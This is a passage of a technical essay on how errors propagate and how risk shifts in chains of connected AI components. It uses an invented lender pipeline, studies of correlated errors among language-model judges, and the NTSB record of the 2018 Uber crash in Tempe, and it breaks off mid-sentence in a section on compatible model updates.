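# Error propagation and changing risk in chains of AI systems

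## What a chain of AI systems is and what testing one part shows

A chain of AI systems is two or more AI systems connected so that the output or decision of one affects the input of another. In a car, a model that estimates depth passes its distances to a model that detects pedestrians. In an office, a model that reads invoices passes the totals to one that looks for fraud. Developers normally test each model separately, which measures how well it performs on the test data but doesn't show whether the whole chain is safe. A chain of good models can still make bad decisions, and its decisions can get worse over time even if nobody changes it.

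Software often contains several models. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) examined the code of 26 open-source applications that rely on machine learning. Most used several models, half used more than five, and one chatbot used 18. The sample is small, and models that share an application do not always feed one another. Driving software is the extreme case. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) counts 18 connected models in Baidu's Apollo system, and Sens and colleagues cite perception systems with up to 28 models.

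### Components and connections

A chain is easiest to picture as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a component: one model, rule or system with its own developer, tests and version. An arrow from v to w means that w uses the output of v. Component v is then upstream of w, and w is downstream of v. The words cover longer paths too, so that everything from which a path of arrows leads to w counts as upstream of w. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, write the output of w on a case x as

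f_w(x) = w( x^(w), f_v(x) for every v with an arrow into w )

where x^(w) is the part of the raw case that w receives directly. Everything else that w receives is some other component's work.

Wu and colleagues assume that the chain runs one way, with no path of arrows leading back to its starting point. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *AI Supply Chains*. In their example, customers use a language model to write articles, which the provider later collects to train the next version. This is a feedback loop, a path by which a system's decisions change the data that it or another system later receives. Every component in a loop is both upstream and downstream of every other.

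What counts as one component of a chain depends partly on who is looking at it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service, which an outside auditor sees as one component and its provider sees as a model, several filters and a queue for human review. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a graph in which each point is a whole organisation. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) counts the code that prepares a model's inputs as part of the component. This is sensible because a change in that code can do as much damage as a change in the model. For studying error and change, the useful unit is any part that somebody can replace without replacing the rest.

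### A lender's chain

Suppose a lender processes loan applications with three components. (All numbers about this lender are invented.) An applicant uploads payslips. A document model reads the monthly income from them and gives the application a forgery score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a more suspicious document. A credit model uses the income and the applicant's debts and repayment history to estimate the probability of default. Finally, a rule written in a few lines of ordinary code refers the application to a person if the forgery score is above 0.8. Otherwise, it declines the application if the estimated probability of default is above 10 percent and approves it if not.

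The graph has three arrows. The document model sends the income to the credit model and the forgery score to the rule, and the credit model sends the default estimate to the rule. So a payslip affects the decision along two routes, and the credit model never receives the forgery score. If a doctored payslip gets a forgery score of 0.79, the credit model receives an inflated income that looks like any other. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hiring tool with a similar structure, in which text recognition feeds text extraction, which feeds a prediction of how good the candidate is.

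The lender can sometimes train the whole chain together, adjusting the document model to get the best final decisions, but Wu and colleagues list obstacles to this, and most lenders would meet several. The document model may belong to a cloud provider, and the customer cannot alter it. That provider may have hundreds or thousands of downstream users, with no obvious way to weigh their errors against each other. Joint training also works by sending an error signal backwards through every model, which some models, such as decision trees, do not allow. The parts may also change on different schedules. A bank might rebuild its credit model every quarter, receive a new document model whenever the vendor releases one, and rewrite the rule in an afternoon.

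Hopkins and colleagues do not regard this division of labour as a defect, since it cuts costs and lets firms specialise. But the downstream firm gives up control. They call control dispersed when the downstream developer cannot undo the effect of an upstream change by substituting another model. The downstream firm may also not know most of the graph, because it knows its own suppliers but often not their suppliers.

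### What a validation result claims

Validation means testing that a component performs well enough for a stated use on a stated kind of input. The second half of that definition is the half that people forget. How often each kind of input reaches a component is its input distribution, here called P, and a validation result always has the form "component w has risk R on inputs drawn from P". In symbols,

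R(w, P) = E[ ℓ(w(z), y) ], with (z, y) drawn from P.

R is the average loss ℓ that w incurs over many randomly drawn cases, each with an input z and a correct answer y. The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Statisticians call this average "risk". A system's risk profile is broader and covers which harms the system can cause, how likely and severe they are, and whom they affect. Two lenders with the same R can have very different risk profiles if one makes its mistakes on the people those mistakes hurt most.

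Now suppose the credit model gets 4 percent of applicants wrong when it receives their true income and 30 percent wrong when it receives an incorrect one. Its developers tested it on old files in which clerks had typed the incomes, with mistakes in 1 percent of them. The measured risk was 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 30, or about 4.3 percent. The lender then connects it to a document model that misreads 10 percent of payslips, and the risk rises to 0.90 × 4 + 0.10 × 30 = 6.6 percent. The credit model has not changed, and its measured risk was correct for the old files. The gap between the inputs a component was validated on and those it now receives is called distribution shift. Here the shift came from inside the chain, because part of P is upstream output. Wu and colleagues note that even on a fixed test set, the inputs to a downstream model change when an upstream model does.

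Medical statisticians have studied this dependence closely in models that predict disease or death. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a validation study shows only how a model performs for one population, one way of measuring and one period. Their clearest example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent. The model's ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic decline in those years, so checking the ranking alone would not have revealed that the model increasingly overestimated risk.

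They also warn that "better" measurements can make a model perform worse, because the model learned from the old ones. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) isolated the effect of measurement in a simulation that closely resembles an upstream change in a chain. They fitted a survival model to a million simulated people with one input, X. They then kept the model fixed and replaced X with another measurement of the same thing, which was shifted by a constant, stretched, noisier, or some mixture of these. The average prediction was wrong in every scenario. The ratio of observed to predicted outcomes, 1.00 with the original measurement, ranged from 0.89 to 1.19. On an accuracy index where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the model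 fell from 0.17 to as low as −0.17. Noise made the model worse at ranking people by risk, while a constant shift had little effect on the ranking.

Even a constant shift would be a problem for the lender, because the rule compares the default estimate with a fixed 10 percent. If the document model starts to read every income somewhat low, the order of applicants may stay the same while the number of refusals rises sharply. The simulation has only one input. A credit model that also uses repayment history might be affected less, but the study doesn't measure how much less.

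Van Calster and colleagues conclude that prediction models are "never truly validated", though they concede that good results from dozens of varied settings would be important and reassuring. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that people can wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for use. A careful lender would ask its supplier which documents the test used and who or what had produced the inputs.

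### Why a learned model is not an interchangeable part

Ordinary software has chains too, and engineers routinely replace parts of them. They can do so because each part has a specification, which states the correct output for a given input. Kästner and colleagues contrast learned models with a tax program in which one module calculates income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong because the income was wrong, the fault lies in the income module, and the deductions module still meets its specification. Fixing one module may expose an existing bug in another, but it should never make a correct system incorrect.

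Nobody can write such a statement for the forgery score. Developers use machine learning when they have only examples and cannot state the right answer in advance. They judge the model by its fit, the share of cases on which it does well. Depending on the problem, 30 percent may be excellent or 99 percent only acceptable. Correct modules combine into a correct program, but when two models are each right 95 percent of the time, the accuracy of the chain depends on which cases they get wrong. A forgery score of 0.62 is neither correct nor incorrect, and the lender's threshold of 0.8 is meaningful only for the version of the document model used to choose it.

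Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is not absolute, since most real specifications are informal or missing and ordinary modules also interfere with each other. In their example, one blog plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it mangles the weather code. Still, with ordinary code an engineer can usually write the missing specification when it is needed and determine which module was at fault.

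*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), describes technical debt, the later cost of engineering done in a hurry. One source of it is entanglement, the way a learned model mixes its inputs together. If a model uses inputs x₁ to xₙ and the distribution of x₁ changes, the weight or use of all the others may change as well. The same can happen when someone adds an input, removes one, or alters a training setting. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also gives an example relevant to anyone buying a document model, in which an upstream signal is badly calibrated and the model that uses it has probably fitted itself to the bad calibration. If somebody then corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model's output may get worse.

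The paper reports experience and contains no measurements, so it cannot show how often such things happen. Taken literally, the slogan is also too strong. In a one-way chain, a change can affect only what lies downstream of it, so a new credit model cannot alter anybody's forgery score. But a diagram of the chain may be missing some connections. Sculley and colleagues describe undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, for example by reading it from a log file. They also describe loops that run through the outside world, as when two firms' trading models react to each other's trades. If the lender's marketing team has been taking incomes from the document model's logs, the vendor's next update will also affect marketing, and nobody will have checked for that effect.

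### Three separate problems

A component's test result depends on P, and other components produce part of P, so a chain can go wrong in three ways that need different remedies.

An error in one component can pass through the rest of the chain. If the document model reads a yearly bonus as monthly pay, the credit model estimates a low risk from that income and the rule approves the application, even though both later components worked as tested. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace chatbot to which an employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a purchased classifier returns "crisis", a language model writes a crisis response, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. How much damage an error does depends on whether later components catch it and on whether errors are correlated, meaning that two components make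 errors on the same cases more often than they would by chance. For example, a blurred scan may distort both the income figure and the forgery score.

An upstream component can also change, and even an improvement can make the chain perform worse. Suppose the vendor releases a better document model that lowers the typical score of forged payslips from about 0.9 to 0.7 and that of genuine ones from about 0.4 to 0.1. The new model separates the two groups better, but the lender's rule still refers a payslip to a person only if it scores at least 0.8, so it now refers hardly any forgeries. Updates also produce negative flips, which are individual cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, even when overall accuracy improves. Retraining the downstream model is the obvious fix, but it can fail. Wu and colleagues use the term "self-defeating improvement" for an upstream improvement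 that leaves a downstream model worse even after retraining, and they produced such cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images.

A chain can also behave differently when none of its components has changed. The lender may start to advertise to people with irregular earnings, whose payslips the document model reads poorly, or forgers may learn which templates get through. The risk profile can then change while the average error barely moves, because the harm falls on different people. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) treats it as a matter of definition that good behaviour in the components does not always produce good behaviour in the whole, so the whole has to be assessed against its own goal.

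An end-to-end test runs the connected chain and judges its final decision. It would show the lender the misread bonus and, if repeated after the vendor's update, the idle threshold. It would provide little evidence about next year's applicants. Research on this last problem seems thin, at least for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on how to validate such systems, placing 105 under behaviour and only 14 under temporal validity, which is roughly whether evidence gathered before release still holds later. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts don't measure the quality of the 14.

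## How an error passes through a chain

People usually estimate a chain's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its stages. If each of n stages is right with probability p, the probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. For five stages that are each right 90 percent of the time, that probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chain fails in about two cases in five.

The formula, which makes long chains look very unreliable, depends on three assumptions. First, a mistake at any stage spoils the final result. Second, no later stage can correct an earlier one. Third, the stages err independently, meaning that a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely.

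Many errors are harmless. In the invented lender example, if the document model misreads a monthly income of 3,000 as 2,990, almost every decision stays the same. The p in the formula should count only the errors that affect the final decision, but a component's own test score usually counts all of them.

The formula also assumes that stages fail independently, which can make it too pessimistic for a plain sequence of stages. Suppose again that each of five stages is wrong on 10 percent of cases. The chain is right on 50 percent of cases if no two stages fail on the same case, and on 90 percent if all five fail on the same cases. The formula gives 59 percent, near the bottom of that range. A blurred scan that makes every one of the lender's models fail spoils only one application. The formula is exact, even without independence, if developers measure each stage's accuracy only on cases that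 all earlier stages got right. They rarely have such figures because they test each model on its own data.

### Correction can matter more than length

The assumption that nothing gets corrected does the most damage to the estimate. Let x(k) be the share of cases that are in a wrong state after k stages. Let e be the new-error rate, the share of right cases that a stage turns wrong, and r the correction rate, the share of wrong cases that a stage puts right. Then

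x(k+1) = x(k)(1 − r) + (1 − x(k))e.

The left-hand term on the right side is the wrong cases that stay wrong, and the other is the right cases that go wrong. The share stops changing when as many cases go wrong as get fixed, which happens at x = e/(e + r). A chain that starts with no errors approaches that level as

x(k) = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ᵏ].

If each stage has a 5 percent error rate (e = 0.05) and corrects nothing, 40 percent of cases are wrong after ten stages, which matches the result of multiplying the success rates, and the share keeps climbing towards 100 percent. If each stage also fixes 30 percent of the errors it receives (r = 0.3), about 14 percent of cases are wrong after ten stages and still about 14 percent after a hundred. Correction helps more in this example than shortening the uncorrected chain to five stages, which would leave 23 percent wrong, or halving its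 error rate, which would leave 22 percent wrong. An error in the corrected chain survives for only about three stages on average (1/r), so errors made much earlier in the chain hardly affect the final result.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation, in terms of accuracy, for a language model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Across eight models and eight datasets, the predictions closely followed the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they started a model from different levels of accuracy, it converged on the same final level, as the formula predicts.

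Their setting is simpler than most chains because one model repeats one task and receives only its latest answer. In a chain of different components, e and r vary from stage to stage. Errors that survive several corrections are also likely to be hard to spot. If so, r would fall along the chain and the formula would be too optimistic.

The formula also implies that if the share of wrong cases is below e/(e + r), another correcting stage will increase it, because the stage introduces more errors than it fixes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured e and r in 29 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer without new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

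In two of Zhang's cases, revision corrected 35 percent of the wrong answers, but accuracy rose in one and fell in the other. Llama-3.1-8B began with only 17 percent of the arithmetic problems right. Revision made 19 percent of those right answers wrong, but there were so few of them that accuracy still rose by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B began with 89 percent of the reading questions right. Revision made only 5.4 percent of those wrong, but they outnumbered the corrected answers, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. By the formula, the error rate would level off at 13.5 percent, above the 10.7 percent the model started with.

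A model revising alone has only its first answer to work from. A later component with a database or a second sensor should be able to correct more errors. To tell whether a review stage helps, the lender would need to measure how many good decisions it changes to bad ones as well as how many errors it catches, and measure again after any upstream model is updated.

### Small errors, thresholds and lost doubt

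So far each case has been simply right or wrong. Many components pass on numbers, and a number can be slightly wrong. What becomes of a slight error depends on the sensitivity of the later stages, which is how far a stage's output moves when its input moves by one unit. If δ is a small error at the start of a chain and the stages have sensitivities s₁ to sₙ, the error at the end is roughly

δ × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

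An error becomes about six times as large after passing through ten stages that each have a sensitivity of 1.2, but shrinks to about a tenth of its original size if each sensitivity is 0.8. Every stage also adds some error of its own, which only later stages can enlarge, so early errors can grow the most.

Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 a month and owes 1,200 a month in repayments, or 40 percent of income. The credit model estimates the probability of default at 9.2 percent, and the rule approves anything up to 10. Now suppose the document model reads the income as 2,850, 5 percent too low, so repayments appear to be 42.1 percent of income. If the default estimate rises by half a percentage point for each extra point of that ratio, it becomes 10.25 percent, which is 11 percent too high. The rule then declines a loan it would have approved with the correct income.

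Multiplying sensitivities cannot describe that last step, because a threshold has no constant sensitivity. An applicant whose estimate moved from 6 to 7 percent would have been approved either way. Most small errors therefore have no effect on the decision, but a few reverse it. The number of reversals depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold, so a lender whose applicants cluster around 10 percent needs a much more accurate document model than one whose applicants are mostly at 2 or 30 percent.

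A stage can also do harm by leaving out information. Say a smudge makes an income ambiguous, and the document model gives a 60 percent probability to 3,800 and 40 percent to 1,800. It passes on a hard label, which is the most likely value without its probability. At 3,800 the credit model estimates a 4 percent risk of default, and the rule approves. At 1,800 the estimate would have been 25 percent. If the credit model had received both values with their probabilities, it could have averaged the two estimates, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 25, and got 12.4 percent, which is above the limit. Better still, the rule could have sent the payslip to a person. The document model wouldn't have to be more accurate for either of these to happen, but it would have to pass on more of what it has already calculated.

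There is some evidence that such signals help in practice. Zhang also trained gates, small classifiers that determine whether to revise an answer from features of the first attempt, including the model's confidence. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 80.8 percent right without revision, 72.3 percent when it always revised, and 86.0 percent with a gate. Gates can also fail badly. On causal reasoning, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm for every result that the gate was chosen without using the test data.

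Probabilities passed on to another component have to be calibrated, so that things given a 60 percent probability turn out true about 60 percent of the time. The downstream component also comes to depend on their scale, as the lender's threshold of 0.8 depends on one version of the forgery score. A plain label carries less information but can be easier to keep stable.

### Checkers that share the mistakes

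Adding a reviewer is a natural way to raise the correction rate. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors, the errors it misses make up 0.5 percent of all outputs. If it catches only half, they make up 2.5 percent. Both results can come from the same reviewer, because it may catch 90 percent of the errors in its own validation set but only half of those the preceding component tends to make.

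How far a reviewer falls short depends on correlated errors. Let p be the share of cases on which the upstream component errs, q the share on which the reviewer's check fails, and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the share of all cases in which an error gets through as

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

This is ordinary probability and isn't specific to AI. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, errors get through 0.5 percent of the time if failures are independent (ρ = 0). A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 2.5 percent, which makes the good reviewer no better than the mediocre one. The correlation cannot exceed about 0.69 with these rates, and at that level the reviewer catches nothing. Banu notes that conventional software has the same problem. Knight and Leveson found that independently developed versions of a program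 failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

For language models, the broadest measurement of shared errors comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on the Hugging Face data, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Helm, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job, and the models' departures from human ratings were also correlated.

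Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even so, shared errors weaken any reviewer that answers the question itself and approves whatever matches. On the Helm questions, it would on average approve 60 percent of the errors on questions it also got wrong. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

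Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. Models with the same base architecture also shared more errors in the Hugging Face data, the only set that recorded architecture. More accurate models shared more errors too, even when their makers and designs differed. Some close matches had no public explanation. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

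Later studies measured what happens when several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, although independent voters of that quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Kohli summarised the loss with a formula from survey statistics,

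effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and ρ = 0.39 that makes 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation would bring it above 2.6. The panel got 72.0 percent right and its best member 71.8. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel.

Part of this correlation could come from hard questions, which all the models are more likely to get wrong. To account for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall, or about 14 percent with finer groups. But the sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible minority readings.

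It is less clear whether a shared base model is the main cause of correlated errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations had an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, though it still outperformed each of its members. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, predicted the same pattern in advance for five open-weight models, each used with two prompts. They found it on one dataset but not on another, where judges built on the same model had slightly less correlated errors than judges built on different ones.

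Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. On 400 pairs of responses, each model picked the better response 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six leading models in the study, using models from different companies made almost no difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07.

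The formula for a reviewer gives rough estimates of what these numbers mean for a chain. A model with 92 percent accuracy would catch about 40 percent of another model's mistakes if their errors had a correlation of 0.56, although its accuracy alone suggests it would catch 92 percent. A small model with 66 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.07 would catch about 55 percent. It would also object to about a third of the good answers, compared with 3 or 4 percent for the stronger reviewer, so few people would want it as their only check. The estimates are rough because the models in the study judged the same pairs separately and did not review each other's work. They do suggest that a lender choosing a reviewer should test it on the actual mistakes of the model it will review, rather than rely on its general accuracy or who made it.

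### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a record of what the car's software did in the seconds before the crash. The record shows in unusual detail how an error moves through a chain in real traffic.

The software worked in stages. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects. A perception stage classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". A prediction stage then estimated where the object would go from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal assigned to its class. For example, the software would normally predict that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. A planning stage steered and braked to avoid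 the predicted paths.

Uber had designed the prediction stage to ignore an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. As NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains, objects classed as "other" had no goal either, and the software treated them as standing still. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the car continued to track her until it hit her. This is what happened to that information:

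| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | In use | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Discarded at each change | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
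| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | In use | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

A few seconds of positions would normally show the simple path of a person crossing a road on foot, but the software discarded those positions each time it reclassified her. Several times the class lasted long enough for a little history to build up, but the software gave a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane the goal of following the traffic, so it predicted a path along the road instead of across it. The perception stage never classed her as a pedestrian. Even the correct class might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal and could predict their path only from their movement while the class stayed the same.

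The wrong labels did so much damage because of how the next stage used them. A system can be unsure whether an object is a bicycle or a car and still have good evidence that it is moving sideways, but this design discarded that evidence when the class was in doubt. The prediction stage treated the latest class as certain, even though the flickering between classes was a sign that none of them could be trusted.

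A threshold then made the outcome worse. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than the 0.71 g (0.71 times the acceleration of gravity) that Uber allowed it to apply. In any such emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would apply it. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, as it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact. A collision slightly too close to avoid therefore got a much weaker response than one that was just avoidable. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

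The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. It attributed this failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The chain relied mainly on the operator to correct errors, but she got no signal when the one-second delay began. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

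The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system that might also have corrected the error, but Uber switched it off during automated driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

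After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also contained other improvements, so the test can't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

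## How an upstream update degrades an unchanged downstream system

After the Tempe crash, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through all of its new software. A company that buys some of its components may receive a new version of one without any such test, and it usually leaves the downstream components frozen, meaning that nobody retrains or adjusts them. Their code and test results stay the same after the upstream update, but those results may no longer apply.

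Suppose the lender's vendor replaces its document model, v, with a new version, v′. The applicants do not change, so the same kinds of payslip arrive in the same proportions. But v′ turns some of those payslips into different incomes and forgery scores. The credit model and the rule now receive inputs from a new distribution, P′, although the lender validated them on the old one, P. For any frozen component w, the effect of the update is

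R(w, P′) − R(w, P),

where R is again the average loss. If the result is positive, w has got worse. The vendor's own tests measure how well v′ reads payslips, which is a different quantity, so they cannot settle whether the result is positive or negative.

When each decision is either right or wrong, an update can raise w's error rate by at most the share of cases whose output it changes, because w can change its decision on a case only if v and v′ give it different outputs for that case. For example, an update that changes the output for 2 percent of payslips can raise w's error rate by at most 2 percentage points. This limit is useful when the output is a label but much less so when it is a score, because a new version usually changes nearly every score at least slightly.

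The software normally gives no warning, because the rule accepts any number between 0 and 1, and a 0.7 from the new model is as valid as a 0.9 from the old one. The chain keeps running and returns decisions at the usual speed.

### A better forgery model that catches fewer forgeries

The lender's unchanged threshold of 0.8 can cause harm when a better document model gives less extreme forgery scores. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are forged.

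| | Old model, threshold 0.8 | New model, threshold 0.8 | New model, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries referred | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Forgeries missed | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Genuine applications referred | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| All referrals | 490 | 160 | 395 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the new model would catch five more forgeries than the old one and send 100 fewer honest applicants to review. But nobody has changed the threshold, so the chain misses 40 forgeries instead of 10.

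Most of the figures a manager sees would improve. Referrals fall by two thirds, and the share that are forged rises from 18 to 38 percent. The rule's accuracy rises from 95.9 to 98.6 percent, because it makes 300 fewer unnecessary referrals and misses only 30 more forgeries. But the lender saves 330 reviews in exchange for those 30 misses, so it loses money overall if a missed forgery costs more than 11 reviews, as it surely does for any sizeable loan.

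The lender can fix this by changing one line of the rule, but it first has to know that the model has changed and have enough known forgeries scored by the new model to choose a threshold. Only one application in a hundred is forged, and some forgeries are discovered only when the borrower stops paying, so collecting enough of them could take months.

### Scale, format, meaning and learned corrections

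In the forgery example, the update changes the scale of the scores. In an extreme version, the new model would halve every score. The applications would keep the same ranking, so any test of ranking would give the same result, but no score could exceed 0.5 and the rule would refer nobody.

An update can change the format of the upstream model's output. Say the old document model wrote an income as "3000" and the new one writes "3.000", as is common in Germany. A strict program might reject the new form, and somebody would notice the failed applications. A less strict program might read it as three, and the credit model would then estimate the applicant's default risk from an income of three euros a month.

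A change of meaning is harder to spot because the output looks the same. The vendor might redefine "monthly income" from pay before tax to pay after tax. An applicant whose income was 3,000 now appears to earn 2,400, so repayments of 1,200 a month go from 40 to 50 percent of income. If each extra percentage point still adds half a point to the default estimate, the estimate rises from 9.2 to 14.2 percent and the lender declines the loan. Both versions read the payslip correctly, so the problem would not appear in the vendor's accuracy figures.

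In the remaining case, the downstream model has learned to correct the old model's errors. Suppose the old document model left out a regular allowance and read every income 5 percent too low. The lender trained its credit model on those readings and on records of who repaid, so the credit model learned to treat a reading of 2,850 as an income of 3,000. When the vendor fixes the error, the credit model receives 3,000 and treats it as about 3,160. For an applicant who owes 1,280 a month, the estimated risk should be 10.5 percent, above the lender's limit of 10 percent. The credit model instead estimates 9.5 percent, and the lender's rule approves the loan.

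The 5 percent error has moved from the document model's output to the credit model's interpretation of that output, and its direction has reversed. If the vendor had removed only half the error, the credit model would have been wrong by about half as much. In this situation, the frozen chain gets worse in proportion to the upstream improvement.

Sculley and colleagues, the Google engineers who described entanglement, call this arrangement a correction cascade. Typically, a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to make a small correction to the first one's output. This is quick and takes little work, but a company that stacks several such corrections can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They advise teams to build the correction into the original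 model or to create a separate model, even though that takes more work. The lender cannot build the correction into the document model because the vendor owns it. It could retrain its own credit model, which often, but not always, solves the problem.

### New errors behind a better average

Even when scale, format and meaning stay the same, a new version gets different cases wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent. The new version might get 7 percent of cases newly right (positive flips) and 4 percent newly wrong (negative flips), while 86 percent are right both times and 3 percent are wrong both times. The gain is the difference between positive and negative flips, 7 − 4 = 3 points. An update with 3 percent positive flips and no negative flips would have the same gain, as would one with 10 percent positive and 7 percent negative.

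*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as a share of all N cases:

NFR = (number of negative flips) / N.

In the example, the negative flip rate is 4 percent. Some later work divides by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 4/90, or 4.4 percent. The two figures differ more when the old version was less accurate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) added negative flip impact, which is the negative flip rate divided by the new version's error rate. Here it is 4/7, so more than half of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make.

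New errors introduced by an update can do more damage in a chain than old errors of the same size. Staff at a lender, for example, may have learned that the old model misreads handwritten payslips and may check those by hand. They have no reason to check the kinds of payslip that the old model always read correctly, so they may miss the updated model's errors on them.

Negative flips can occur even without new training data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that a model with a different architecture, trained on the same data, may make fewer errors in total yet get some cases wrong that the old model got right. It also describes an equivalent loss of robustness, in which the new model fails on a deliberately altered input that the old model handled correctly. For a lender, this could mean that an old forgery trick starts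 to work again.

### Compatible updates

Researchers have tried for several years to produce updates with fewer negative flips. Their aim is to find the most accurate new model v′ subject to

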